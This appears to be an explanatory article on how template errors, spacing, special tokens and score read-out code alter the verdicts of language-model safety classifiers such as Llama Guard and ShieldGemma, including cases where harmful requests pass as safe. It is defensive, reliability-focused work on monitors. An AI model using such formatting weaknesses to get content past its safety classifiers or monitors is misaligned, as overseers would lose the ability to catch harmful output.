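# How prompt formatting and template errors change the verdicts of language-model safety classifiers

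## How a language model gives a safety verdict, and where formatting enters

A safety classifier is a program that labels text or behaviour as acceptable or harmful. Companies that run chatbots, coding agents and online platforms use these classifiers to block requests, withhold replies and pick out conversations for human review. Many of these classifiers are language models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, for example, describes the company's detection system as a set of "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models". Software inserts the text to be judged into a prompt with a policy and instructions, and the model answers with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

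The label depends on the whole prompt, not only on the text being judged. An engineer might add a space after a colon, ask for "Yes" instead of "unsafe", or leave out a marker at the start of the prompt. These are meaning-preserving changes, since a competent human reader would decide exactly as before, but they can still alter the model's verdict.

### One message, from template to action

A user who asks a chatbot how to "kill" a process in Linux wants to stop a running program. The request is harmless, but it shares a verb with harmful requests. Test sets include such prompts on purpose. The XSTest collection has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

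Suppose the chatbot's operator uses Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta. A guard model is a language model trained to label user prompts or model responses as safe or unsafe. The operator can use it to screen what users send or what the chatbot writes back.

The operator's software begins by filling a template, which is fixed text with slots. Meta publishes the full template for Llama Guard 4. The filled prompt opens with a marker for the beginning of the text and a header for a user's turn. It then contains a sentence stating the task, a list of fourteen hazard categories from "S1: Violent Crimes" to "S14: Code Interpreter Abuse", and the conversation, in which the Linux question follows the word "User", a colon and a space. The closing instruction is to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the content is unsafe, to list the violated categories on a second line.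 A marker then closes the user's turn and a header opens the assistant's, so whatever the model writes next is its answer. This layout goes back to the first version of the guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) lists its four ingredients: the guidelines, the type of classification (user prompt or model response), the conversation and the output format.

The markers and headers contain special tokens, which are reserved symbols that stand for structure. The template also puts tags in capitals and angle brackets around the category list and the conversation. These tags look much like special tokens, but Meta's documentation classes them as normal text. A typing error in a tag leaves slightly odd text, while one in a special token turns the reserved symbol into a string of ordinary characters and removes the structural signal.

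A tokenizer then splits the prompt into tokens, the units that the model processes, and the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The user ctdfuji opened a thread titled *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and maintains software for running them. In that thread, the user devanshamin posted results for two conversations. The first contained a version of the Linux question and a chatbot's reply explaining the "kill" command, and the guard gave "safe" a probability of 0.9998. In the second, a user who felt low was advised to go to a bar and get drunk, and the guard gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.9747.

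The operator then compares the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page that carries Meta's model card, describes taking this probability from the first token of the answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the Linux exchange passes. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones.

Finally, the software lets the message through, blocks it, or passes it on for closer inspection. In some systems, the verdict only decides what another model reads. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose content for a slower safety model. In some circumstances, the slower model runs asynchronously so that the user does not have to wait.

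### How a space changes the input

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the example of "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it, which a tokenizer may represent in three different ways.

Most current language models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The tokenizer's developers split a large body of text into bytes, then repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, but adding or removing a single space can change them. In Llama 3.1, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) illustrates, the letter "D" is token 35, while "D" with a leading space is token 423. The token numbers don't indicate that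 both contain the same letter, so the model must learn any connection between them from its training text.

The same thing happens inside templates. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two programs that build a Llama 2 chat prompt, which begins with a start-of-text marker and an instruction tag in square brackets. Hugging Face's code joins the marker and tag as text and then tokenizes the result, so the opening bracket becomes token 29961. Axolotl, a program for training models, tokenizes them separately and joins the resulting token numbers, so the bracket becomes token 518, which prints with a space in front. The first Llama Guard is a Llama 2 model, and the template Meta publishes for it opens with the same marker and tag, so its users can run into the same mismatch.

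A newline can also disappear during tokenization. In another example from hamel.dev, the training program encoded the word "Ok", a newline and a turn marker as three tokens. A server passed the same text to the tokenizer as one string and got back two tokens, without the newline. An engineer reading the server's code would still have seen the newline in the right place.

Tokenizers also differ in how they treat whitespace. *TokSuite* (2025) distinguishes four policies. Some tokenizers reduce tabs, newlines and runs of spaces to a single space, so an extra blank line never reaches the model. Others preserve whitespace, using tokens learned from data, predefined tokens of various sizes, or one token per character. An edit that has no effect on one classifier can therefore add several tokens to another's input, so a robustness result for one model family cannot be assumed to hold for another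 without testing.

### Two ways to read the verdict

The simpler method is to let the model generate text and search that text for a label. Mozilla.ai documents this kind of rule on the page *Llama Guard* for its any-guardrail library, which marks an input as invalid if the generated text contains "unsafe", regardless of case, and as valid otherwise. An input therefore passes if the answer is empty or is in an unexpected format that lacks the word. If a template fault stopped the model from producing either label, the software would mark the affected inputs as valid, whether or not they were safe.

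Parsing also discards the model's degree of certainty. In *Tutorial*, a post on using Llama Guard 3 as a classifier, the Hugging Face user LuisVasquezBSC points out that if "unsafe" has a probability of 60 percent and the software samples its answer according to the probabilities, three runs on the same content would give "unsafe" about twice and "safe" about once. Software that always takes the most probable token avoids this variation, but it returns "unsafe" whether the probability is 51 percent or 99 percent.

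The alternative is to skip the generated text and compare the model's scores for the two label words. If z_u is the logit for "unsafe" and z_s the logit for "safe", then

p(unsafe) = exp(z_u) / (exp(z_u) + exp(z_s)).

With invented values of z_u = 1 and z_s = 3, the formula gives a score of 2.72 / (2.72 + 20.09), or about 0.12, and the item passes at a threshold of 0.5. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, since the formula equals 1 / (1 + exp(z_s − z_u)). If a change of format raised z_u from 1 to 3.5 and left z_s unchanged, the score would rise to about 0.62 and the operator's software would flag the item.

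The gap also indicates which verdicts are most likely to change. LuisVasquezBSC ran the Linux exchange through Llama Guard 3 and obtained a probability of 0.00004 for "unsafe". If nearly all the remaining probability was on "safe", the gap was about 10 in favour of "safe", and a small disturbance would not change the verdict. For the advice to get drunk, the same calculation on devanshamin's figure gives a gap of about 3.7 in favour of "unsafe". If the gap were only 0.2, a very small disturbance could change the verdict. The number of verdicts a formatting change alters therefore depends partly on how many items lie near the threshold, and almost any classifier will look stable on a test set of obvious cases.

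Google's ShieldGemma is a set of guard models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a principle. The ShieldGemma Team, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), uses a slightly more general formula that divides the log likelihoods of the two words by a temperature T and adds a constant α, which pulls every score towards one half. The team reports its results with T = 1 and α = 0. The formula then reduces to the one above, because a log likelihood is a logit minus a quantity common to all tokens, which cancels. The team also gave its own prompts to GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and converted the log probability of the first token into a probability of violation.

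Code that reads scores can check the wrong position or the wrong token. LuisVasquezBSC observed that Llama Guard 3 begins its answers with a blank line, so the first generated token is whitespace, not a label. The tutorial fixes this by appending the blank line to the prompt, which makes the label the next token. In ctdfuji's thread, devanshamin's output lists "unsafe" as token 39257, but the code in the last reply swaps two digits and looks up token 39527. The code runs without an error and prints the probability of an unrelated token.

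A subtler weakness of the two-word formula is that it always returns a plausible number, even when the model was about to write something else. If "safe" has a probability of 0.002 and "unsafe" 0.001, the formula gives a score of 0.33 for "unsafe". A careful operator also records the combined probability of the two labels, which here is only 0.003.

### What the model saw in training

How much a given format matters depends on the model's training data. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on one layout, using three quarters of a dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. They dropped categories at random and shuffled the category numbers to keep the model from memorizing the format. This exposed the model to different category lists but did not vary the tags, line breaks or closing instruction.

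Other guards accept a policy that the operator writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this design with traditional classifiers, which need retraining whenever the policy changes. The operator can change the policy but must keep the message format. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models on its own format, harmony, and the model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, warns that the model "will not work correctly" without it.

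A judge is a language model instructed to score, label or compare the output of other models. It is usually a general-purpose model trained on conversations in a certain chat format but not on any particular safety template. There is therefore a correct chat format for a judge, but no single correct wording for the classification task. For example, when Artificial Analysis wanted to include two general gpt-oss models in its comparison, it found no classifier template in their model cards, so it wrote a short instruction of its own. It presents those results as exploratory.

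A monitor is a safety classifier that watches a deployed model's conversations or actions. Either a guard or a judge can serve as a monitor. In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a participant from the company said that several monitors, including older models, check every trajectory (the record of an agent's steps). If those monitors share one prompt, its format may suit some of them better than others.

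### Five kinds of change

The possible changes fall into five kinds, according to the part of the prompt that an engineer or a user alters.

| Kind of change | Example with the Linux question |
|---|---|
| Template and special tokens | The prompt has two start-of-text markers, or lacks the header for the assistant's turn |
| Separators and spacing | A newline follows "User:" in place of a space |
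| Label words and their order | The model must answer "Yes" or "No", or the instruction names "unsafe" before "safe" |
| Policy wording and layout | The policy lists category names alone, or names with descriptions |
| Form of the judged text | The user writes "what's the way to kill a linux process??" |

A reader can usually see at once that a change to a template, separator or label word has kept the meaning the same. Changes to a policy are harder to judge. Meta lets operators list category names alone or add a description to each, and its description of "Violent Crimes" includes unlawful violence toward animals, which isn't clear from the name alone. If a classifier changes its verdict on a dog-fighting post after the operator adds the description, it may simply be applying a clearer rule. Paraphrasing the judged text can also change its meaning, by softening a threat or dropping a detail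 that made a request dangerous. Experiments on policies and paraphrases therefore need some check that a human reader would still make the same decision.

### Template errors and free choices

Two prompts can differ because one contains a template error, meaning that it departs from the format on which the developer trained the model. Engineers found errors of this type in published prompts for Llama Guard. Prompts can also differ by free choice, when several formats are equally valid and the engineer has to pick one.

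Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) explains that a developer can mark the turns of a conversation in many ways before training, and none is obviously best, but users need to keep to the format the model was trained on. The post calls a wrong format a "silent error" because the software raises no exception and the model merely performs worse. The company's current documentation, *Chat templates*, lists some routine causes. A program may add special tokens to a prompt that already has them, or it may omit the tokens that open the assistant's turn. In the second case, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, so a guard could well add to that message where the software looks for "safe".

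Meta's documentation for *Llama Guard 3* capitalizes the template's role names, "User" and "Agent", and warns that this capitalization differs from that of the underlying Llama 3.1 model. An engineer who tidied the template by making the two consistent would introduce an error.

Even a strict template leaves some free choices. The any-guardrail library appends an instruction to gpt-oss-safeguard's policy so that replies end in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", as its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents, while Artificial Analysis asked the same model for a short piece of structured data containing "unsafe" or "safe". Both prompts follow the harmony format. An engineer can correct a template error by restoring the documented format, but with a free choice the operator can only measure how much the verdicts change from one valid format to another.

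### Misses, false alarms and flips

Three rates describe such movements. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes as safe. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes between two versions of a prompt. Artificial Analysis reports recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

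The counts below are invented. They describe one classifier that judges the same 1,000 items under format A and format B.

| Verdict | Harmful items | Harmless items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged under both formats | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| Flagged under A, passed under B | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Passed under A, flagged under B | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Passed under both formats | 28 | 750 | 778 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

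Under format A, the classifier misses 40 of the 200 harmful items, a miss rate of 20 percent, and flags 40 of the 800 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Under format B, the miss rate is 25 percent and the false alarm rate is 4 percent. Accuracy falls only from 92.0 to 91.8 percent because the additional misses and the avoided false alarms nearly cancel, but the verdict changes on 62 items, a flip rate of 6.2 percent.

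An operator can compute a flip rate on live traffic because it does not require correct labels, but without those labels it cannot show which of the two formats is better. The flip rate also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. In the example, 17 percent of the harmful items flip, but only 3.5 percent of the harmless ones. In ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, about 7 percent of the prompts are toxic. At the same two rates, 4.4 percent of all its prompts would flip, and most of those would be harmless.

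Researchers also count flips in different ways. Some might include only items that the classifier first judged correctly, or only changes from "unsafe" to "safe". A study that compares ten formats instead of two can report the average flip rate across pairs of formats or the share of items that change at least once, which cannot fall as the study adds formats. A classifier that samples its answers will flip some items even when it receives the identical prompt twice, so a formatting effect has to exceed that baseline.

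## Llama Guard and wrongly built prompts

Users have reported template errors in the discussion threads on Llama Guard's Hugging Face pages. In the best-documented case, Meta reproduced the result and a correction followed. In another, the user blamed the template but never posted the prompt. These reports show that template errors occur but not how often, because people rarely post about a classifier that is working. In most of the reported cases, the faulty set-up still returned an ordinary "safe" or "unsafe", often with a valid category code, so users could not detect the error from the output's format.

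### The documented prompt for Llama Guard 3

Llama Guard 3 comes in three versions. The 1B and 8B models take only text, and the 11B-Vision model also takes an image. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prints one template for all of them, with these parts in this order:

| Part | Content | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Start-of-text marker, header for a user's turn, blank line | Always |
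| Image token | Signals that an image accompanies the text | 11B-Vision only |
| Task sentence | Asks about unsafe content in "User" or "Agent" messages | The role must match the text being judged |
| Category list | S1 to S13 between two tags, with or without descriptions | The 8B model also supports S14 |
| Conversation | Messages that begin "User:" or "Agent:", between two tags | No agent reply when judging a user's message |
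| Output instruction | Limits the assessment to the last message of the chosen role and sets the form of the answer | The role appears here again |
| Closing | End-of-turn marker, header for the assistant's turn | Always |

The image token is easy to get wrong because the printed template contains it, but the two text-only models must not receive it. Meta tells developers to remove the token for text-only use but does not mention the space between it and the word "Task". A developer who deletes only the token leaves a leading space, which may change how the tokenizer encodes "Task". The template for Llama Guard 4 has neither the token nor the space at that point.

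The role is another source of error. To judge a chatbot's reply, the developer writes "Agent" in both places and includes the user's message as context. Some stored templates choose the role automatically. One, in a *tokenizer config* file for a compressed copy of the first Llama Guard, counts the messages and writes "User" for an odd number and "Agent" for an even number. If a user had sent two messages and the chatbot had not yet replied, this template would produce a prompt about agent messages that do not exist, unless other code rejected the conversation first.

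Meta's documentation is slightly inconsistent, so even someone copying the prompt carefully has to choose between versions. The list of special tokens gives one marker for the end of a turn, while the template uses another. The template says "according to our safety policy", but the worked example below it says "according our safety policy", an error already present in the prompt printed by Inan and colleagues. The example also drops a blank line after the conversation and adds the word "message" to the final instruction. Meta does not state which wording matches the training data.

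The format also changes between generations:

| Version | Opening of the prompt | Category codes | Ninth category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Llama 2 start marker, instruction tag in square brackets | Six codes beginning with O | None |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 start marker, same instruction tag | S1 to S11 | Hate |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3 start marker, turn headers | S1 to S13, plus S14 for the 8B model | Indiscriminate Weapons |
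| Llama Guard 4 | Same start marker, renamed turn headers | S1 to S14 | Indiscriminate Weapons |

Meta's template shows that Llama Guard 2, though built on Llama 3, keeps a tag from Llama 2. A developer who assumed that it used Llama 3's chat format would build the wrong prompt. The category numbers also changed between versions of Llama Guard, so software can misread the answer. In Hugging Face's example for Llama Guard 4, a question about making a bomb returns "unsafe" and "S9", which software still using Llama Guard 2's category names would log as hate speech.

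Configuration files can preserve an old format in the same way. Developers who run Llama Guard through NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit paste the template into a file, and the example in NVIDIA's documentation uses the first-generation format. If a developer later installed Llama Guard 3 and kept the file, the new tokenizer would treat the old start marker as ordinary text. The model would still receive a readable question about safety, so it might well answer in the expected form.

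### A false alarm in Meta's own example

In April 2024, MarktHart reported in *Given example code results in S1* that the code published with Llama Guard 2 returned "S1: Violent Crimes" for the harmless exchange it contained. Meta reproduced the fault and attributed it to the way the example created the input prompt. A second example, in Meta's llama-recipes repository, worked as expected, which is evidence for Meta's explanation because a fault in the model should have affected both examples.

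On April 19, in *template-format*, pcuenq submitted a correction to the model's chat template, the stored program that turns a list of messages into a prompt. It added one line and removed one, and a colleague merged it the same day. Neither thread explains what was wrong with the old template. The line count gives little indication of how much changed, because model repositories often store a whole chat template as a single line of a configuration file. Replacing that line could correct one space or rewrite the entire prompt.

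MarktHart also found that the same code gave "safe" in float16, a 16-bit format for the model's numbers. Changing the format alters the rounding in each calculation, usually by very little. If rounding alone reversed the verdict, the scores for the two labels were probably close together under the faulty prompt, which they should not have been for an obviously harmless exchange. By comparison, LuisVasquezBSC's result for the Linux question on Llama Guard 3 implied a gap of about 10 between the two logits.

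An engineer who tried only float16 would have seen the right answer and left the faulty template in place. One who tried both number formats might have blamed the format for the wrong answer.

### Reading the score of a blank line

Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which was a single token. Code that still expects the label to be the first token fails on Llama Guard 3, which outputs a blank line before the label.

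The wrong and the corrected readings differ by one short string. This is a simplified version of LuisVasquezBSC's code:

```python
prompt = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(chat, tokenize=False)

# Wrong: the first generated token is the blank line
inputs = tokenizer([prompt], return_tensors="pt")

# Corrected: the prompt supplies the blank line,
# so the first generated token is the label
inputs = tokenizer([prompt + "\n\n"], return_tensors="pt")

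# The same in both cases
outputs = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=1,
                         output_logits=True,
                         return_dict_in_generate=True)
probs = torch.softmax(outputs.logits[0], dim=-1)
score = probs[0, UNSAFE_TOKEN_ID]
```

The wrong version runs without an error and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives the blank line a probability of 0.9999. The probability of "unsafe" at that position then cannot exceed 0.0001, whatever the text contains, so every item passes at a threshold of 0.5 and the miss rate is 100 percent. On ToxicChat, where about 7 percent of prompts are toxic, the classifier would still be about 93 percent accurate, so an operator who checked only accuracy could overlook the fault.

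LuisVasquezBSC also rejected the Hugging Face function compute_transition_scores, which returns probabilities only for the tokens that the model generated. If the model answers "safe", the function doesn't return the probability of "unsafe". An operator who wants to apply a threshold to every item needs that probability whichever answer the model gives.

The blank line probably comes from where the template ends. In output that kz919 posted from an ordinary Llama 3.2 chat model, the prompt ends with the assistant's header followed by token 271, which stands for two newlines. Meta's printed template for Llama Guard 3 stops at the header, so the guard may be generating the two newlines itself. If so, switching to a template that included them would move the label to the first position, and code that still read the second position would get the wrong token.

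### Bomb requests that passed as safe

In *Seems not working correctly?*, jamie-de reported that Llama Guard 3 1B labeled all requests such as "Tell me how to make bombs" as "safe", and that when it did answer "unsafe", the category made no sense. The 8B model seemed to do what jamie-de wanted.

Meta asked for examples. jamie-de replied that it was a user error, because they had not applied the template correctly, and closed the thread without posting the prompt. The misses could therefore have come from a missing header, a leftover image token or something else. jamie-de also did not say whether the 8B model had received the same faulty prompt. If it had, the larger model still worked despite an error that disabled the smaller one, but one user's impression is not enough to establish that.

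The fault produced a false alarm in MarktHart's case but misses here, so an operator cannot assume that a badly built prompt will only cause false alarms. jamie-de noticed the problem because any guard should flag the test request. Most ordinary traffic is harmless, so repeated "safe" verdicts on it would have looked normal.

### Five unstable queries out of seventeen

A different user tested how far Llama Guard 3 1B agreed with itself. webr3, in *inconsistent results*, sent 17 short queries to the model 15 times each and counted a query as inconsistent if either the verdict or the category changed. Twelve queries gave the same result every time. The other five did not:

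| Query | Verdicts | Categories when unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| News of an earthquake in San Francisco | 10 safe, 5 unsafe | S1 twice; S2, S4 and S7 once each |
| Making a weapon from household items | 15 unsafe | S9 nine times, S1 four times, S2 twice |
| A call to bully someone on Twitter | 15 unsafe | S2 nine times, S3 four times, S1 and S4 once each |
| A prediction that Tesla stock will crash | 15 unsafe | S5 twelve times, S1 twice, S4 once |
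| A claim that the iPhone 15 causes cancer | 15 unsafe | S5 fourteen times, S2 once |

By webr3's count, 29 percent of the queries were inconsistent, but only the earthquake query, 6 percent of the set, changed between "safe" and "unsafe". The repeat baseline is lower still if it means the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree. For the earthquake query, 50 of the 105 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 48 percent, which averages to 2.8 percent over all 17 queries.

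The category changes still matter to an operator who handles each category differently. One run assigned the Tesla prediction to S4, the code for child sexual exploitation. A stable verdict can also be wrong. Meta defines S5, defamation, as verifiably false content about a real, living person that could injure their reputation. A forecast about a company's shares does not fit that definition, yet the model classified it as unsafe in all 15 runs.

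Sampling is a plausible cause, because it makes uncertain verdicts vary from run to run. webr3's script does not set whether to sample, so the defaults stored with the model apply. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. If the defaults turned sampling on at a temperature of 1, the earthquake query's ten "safe" verdicts in 15 would suggest that "safe" had a probability of about two thirds, or a logit gap of only 0.7.

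A faulty template could not explain the variation by itself, because the script builds the same prompt for a given query every time. It could contribute by pushing the two labels' probabilities closer together, so that sampling would change the verdict more often.

No one in the thread settled the question. A second user reported similar results and wrote that setting the temperature to 0 had not helped. That setting should make the model take the most probable token each time, which suggests that sampling is not the whole explanation. But the user posted no code, so the setting may not have taken effect. If it did, small numerical differences between runs on a graphics processor could still change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Hugging Face's Llama Guard 4 example turns sampling off explicitly, and repeating webr3's test with that option would have distinguished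 sampling from numerical differences.

The second user got more consistent output by placing "Evaluate the safety similar to PG13:" before each query, though the labels were then "slightly off". The prefix changed the text the guard was classifying, and perhaps the standard it applied, so it did not preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Faults that nobody traced

In two other threads, the verdicts changed completely and no one established why. In *Llama Guard 1B Model Predictions After Quantization*, Baharababah compared the original Llama Guard 3 1B with quantized copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The original gave a mixture of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. The quantized copies labelled everything "unsafe" with the original tokenizer and everything "safe" with their own. The dependence on the tokenizer suggests a tokenization problem, but quantization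 could have contributed too.

In the other case, *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision*, a user got "unsafe" for certain images on a local machine but always "safe" from TGI, Hugging Face's server software. Unlike Meta's template, the prompt the user posted for the server opens and closes with the older Llama 2 markers, and it lacks turn headers and the tags around the category list. But the user wrote that the problem persisted with other prompt styles, and a commenter guessed that the server was treating the model as text-only. If the model never received the image, "safe" may have been a reasonable verdict on the text alone.

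### ShieldGemma's two input routes

One of the two ways to build a prompt for Google's ShieldGemma is to write out the whole text. The paper *ShieldGemma* prints one version for user prompts and another for model responses, with different opening sentences, safety principles and closing questions. For example, the hate speech principle begins with "The prompt shall not contain or seek generation of" in the version for user prompts and "The chatbot shall not generate" in the version for responses. A developer who reuses the user prompt version for responses has to change all three parts and add the response itself.

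The second way is to pass the messages to a chat template. Rocketknight1, in *Add chat template*, contributed one that takes a list of messages and a guideline. The demonstration uses one message for a user prompt and two for a prompt with a response. The developer doesn't have to type the markers by hand but still supplies the text of the guideline. The demonstration uses "Don't commit crimes", which is far shorter than the principles on which Google trained the model.

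A ready-made template can also differ from the documented wording. Ollama, a program for running models locally, packages ShieldGemma with a template that always opens with a sentence about "an AI response to a prompt", even when there is only a user's prompt to judge. The paper *ShieldGemma* uses a different opening in that case. Whether the difference changes any verdicts is an open question.

The possible read-out faults also depend on the guard. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library compares ShieldGemma's scores for "Yes" and "No" at the last position of the prompt, as its *shield gemma* page documents, and passes an item if the result is below 0.5. If a template change put a blank line before the answer, those scores would come from the wrong position. For Llama Guard, the library searches the generated text instead, so a leading blank line does no harm.

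### Doubled start markers and the missing experiment

The start-of-text marker is usually duplicated because the chat template writes it into the prompt as text and the tokenizer then adds another by default. LuisVasquezBSC's corrected code follows both steps and leaves that default on, so it probably sends two markers. The guard still gave a clear "safe" for the Linux exchange, which suggests that the extra marker, if present, had little effect on that easy case. Developers can avoid the problem by setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing the prompt, or by letting the chat template produce the tokens directly.

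Users of chat models have tended to regard the duplicate BOS ("beginning of sequence") marker as harmless. A reply to kz919 described its effect on quality as small, and a user in *two BOS token id is right?* noticed no difference in performance after removing it. Neither posted a measurement. Their impressions are also a poor guide to classifiers, because a chat model can word its reply differently and remain just as helpful, while any change to a guard's one-word verdict reverses it.

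Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found this fault in Attention Tracker, a published safety tool. The tool looks for prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to give a model new instructions. It measures how much of the model's attention falls on the user's instruction, so it needs the instruction's token positions. The second marker shifted every later token by one position, so the tool measured the wrong span. A related error added one to the tool's length counts for both the instruction and the data. Kawasaki and Lee corrected the code and reported only the corrected results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

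Removing a duplicate start marker can be a mistake, because it can move the prompt away from the format the model was trained on. In *Expected Processor Behavior*, fhenkel noticed two start markers and an unclosed user turn in the prompts for ShieldGemma 2, Google's image safety classifier. Google replied that both were expected because it had trained the model on that template.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a guard model on the same items with correct, missing, doubled and wrong special tokens. Studies that compare guards still have to choose how to handle those tokens. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guards that judge conversations containing retrieved documents, used one prompt for every model except Llama Guard 3 and 4, which received the special tokens in their model cards. The shared prompt closely follows Llama Guard's layout, with the same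 tags and nearly the same instructions, so the scores of guards trained on a different layout may partly reflect the unfamiliar prompt.

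## Separators and spacing in classification prompts

Someone writing a prompt for a general-purpose judge is usually free to choose the separator. "Message: ", "MESSAGE - " and "message" followed by a newline all introduce a field clearly. Researchers have tested this choice in controlled experiments, mostly with exam questions and general text classification. The results give a reason to test safety classifiers too, but they don't show how separators affect those classifiers' verdicts.

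### A grammar of equivalent formats

Much of the later work responds to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates many formats for the same prompt. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a name, a separator and a slot for text, as in `Passage: <text>`. A format joins several fields with a connecting string, as in `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>`. The grammar can change these parts:

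| Part | Examples of permitted values |
|---|---|
| Separator after a field's name | Colon and space, dash, newline and tab |
| String between fields | Space, newline, comma, double bar |
| Casing of the name | Unchanged, title case, capitals, lower case |
| Numbering of options | 1, A, a, Roman numerals |
| Wrapper around the number | (A), A., [A] |

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields with the same names and differ only in these parts. The grammar can turn "Passage" into "PASSAGE" but not into "Text", because a synonym might change the meaning. Other rules exclude formats that a person would be unlikely to write. For example, a newline cannot follow a field's name if the fields share a line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

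### Searching for the best and worst format

The spread is the difference between the best and worst score over a set of equivalent formats. If m(p) is the accuracy under format p, then

spread = max m(p) − min m(p).

Computing it exactly is expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 test items, the model would have to answer 320,000 prompts for a single task. Sclar and colleagues' tool, FormatSpread, estimates the spread from far fewer. It treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payouts, where a correct answer is a win, and decides which one to try next by a method called Thompson sampling:

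1. Each format starts with a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the accuracy x of the task's original format. The distribution is Beta(α, 5), with α = 5x / (1 − x) or 1.1, whichever is larger.
2. The program draws one random value from every format's distribution.
3. It tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of new items.
4. It adds the number of correct answers to that format's first parameter and the number of wrong answers to its second.
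5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has spent half the budget. It then searches for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest value each time and keeping all the earlier counts.

If the original format has an accuracy of 60 percent, every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 0.60. A format that then gets 14 of 20 items right moves to Beta(21.5, 11), with a mean of 0.66 and less uncertainty. Formats that do well get more tests, and the program soon stops testing mediocre ones. With 51,200 evaluations over 320 formats, this search came within 1 accuracy point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the tests were divided equally among the formats.

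A simpler way to search for a good format would be to change one part of the prompt at a time and keep whatever helped. To test whether this could work, Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, which is what random ordering would produce. An engineer who gains two points by adding a space therefore has little basis for predicting what the next edit will do.

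### How far accuracy moved

The main experiment used 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with human-written instructions. The researchers also looked for "socially impactful" tasks, such as sorting passages by type of stereotype, so the set was somewhat related to moderation. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples and the item to classify. The examples and their order stayed fixed, so only the formatting varied.

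With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the effect. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread. Testing twenty would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks.

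For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points. The search that found 7.5 points covered far fewer formats, so it had fewer chances to find extreme ones. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, also over 320 formats, although the researchers scored its answers differently. GPT-3.5 was probably much more stable, but its spread was still at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks.

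Separators affected accuracy more often than casing did. On 43 percent of the tasks examined, at least two separators gave clearly different accuracies, meaning that the middle half of one separator's results did not overlap with the middle half of the other's. For casing, the figure was 3 percent. Separators are therefore the better place to start for an operator with time for only a few tests.

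A single edit sometimes moved accuracy from very low to high. On the stereotype task, which has four possible labels, accuracy was 4.3 percent with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 percent with a space instead. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so the model must have systematically chosen wrong labels when the prompt used colons.

### When the better model depends on the format

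A format that helps one model may not help another, so comparing models under one shared prompt can rank them incorrectly. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in only 57 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

As a result, changing the format can reverse the ranking of two models. Sclar and colleagues measured how often a model that led by at least 2 points under one format trailed by at least 2 under another. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the probability was 14 percent. In 76 percent of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so a researcher who tested only one format could have reported a significant result for either model, depending on the format. An operator who compares several guards or judges under one prompt could be misled in the same way.

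### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character separating worked examples. They tried the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 41.5 percent with "#" to 65.0 percent with "!". The "±23%" in the paper's abstract is this full range from worst to best, not 23 points in either direction. The range was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B.

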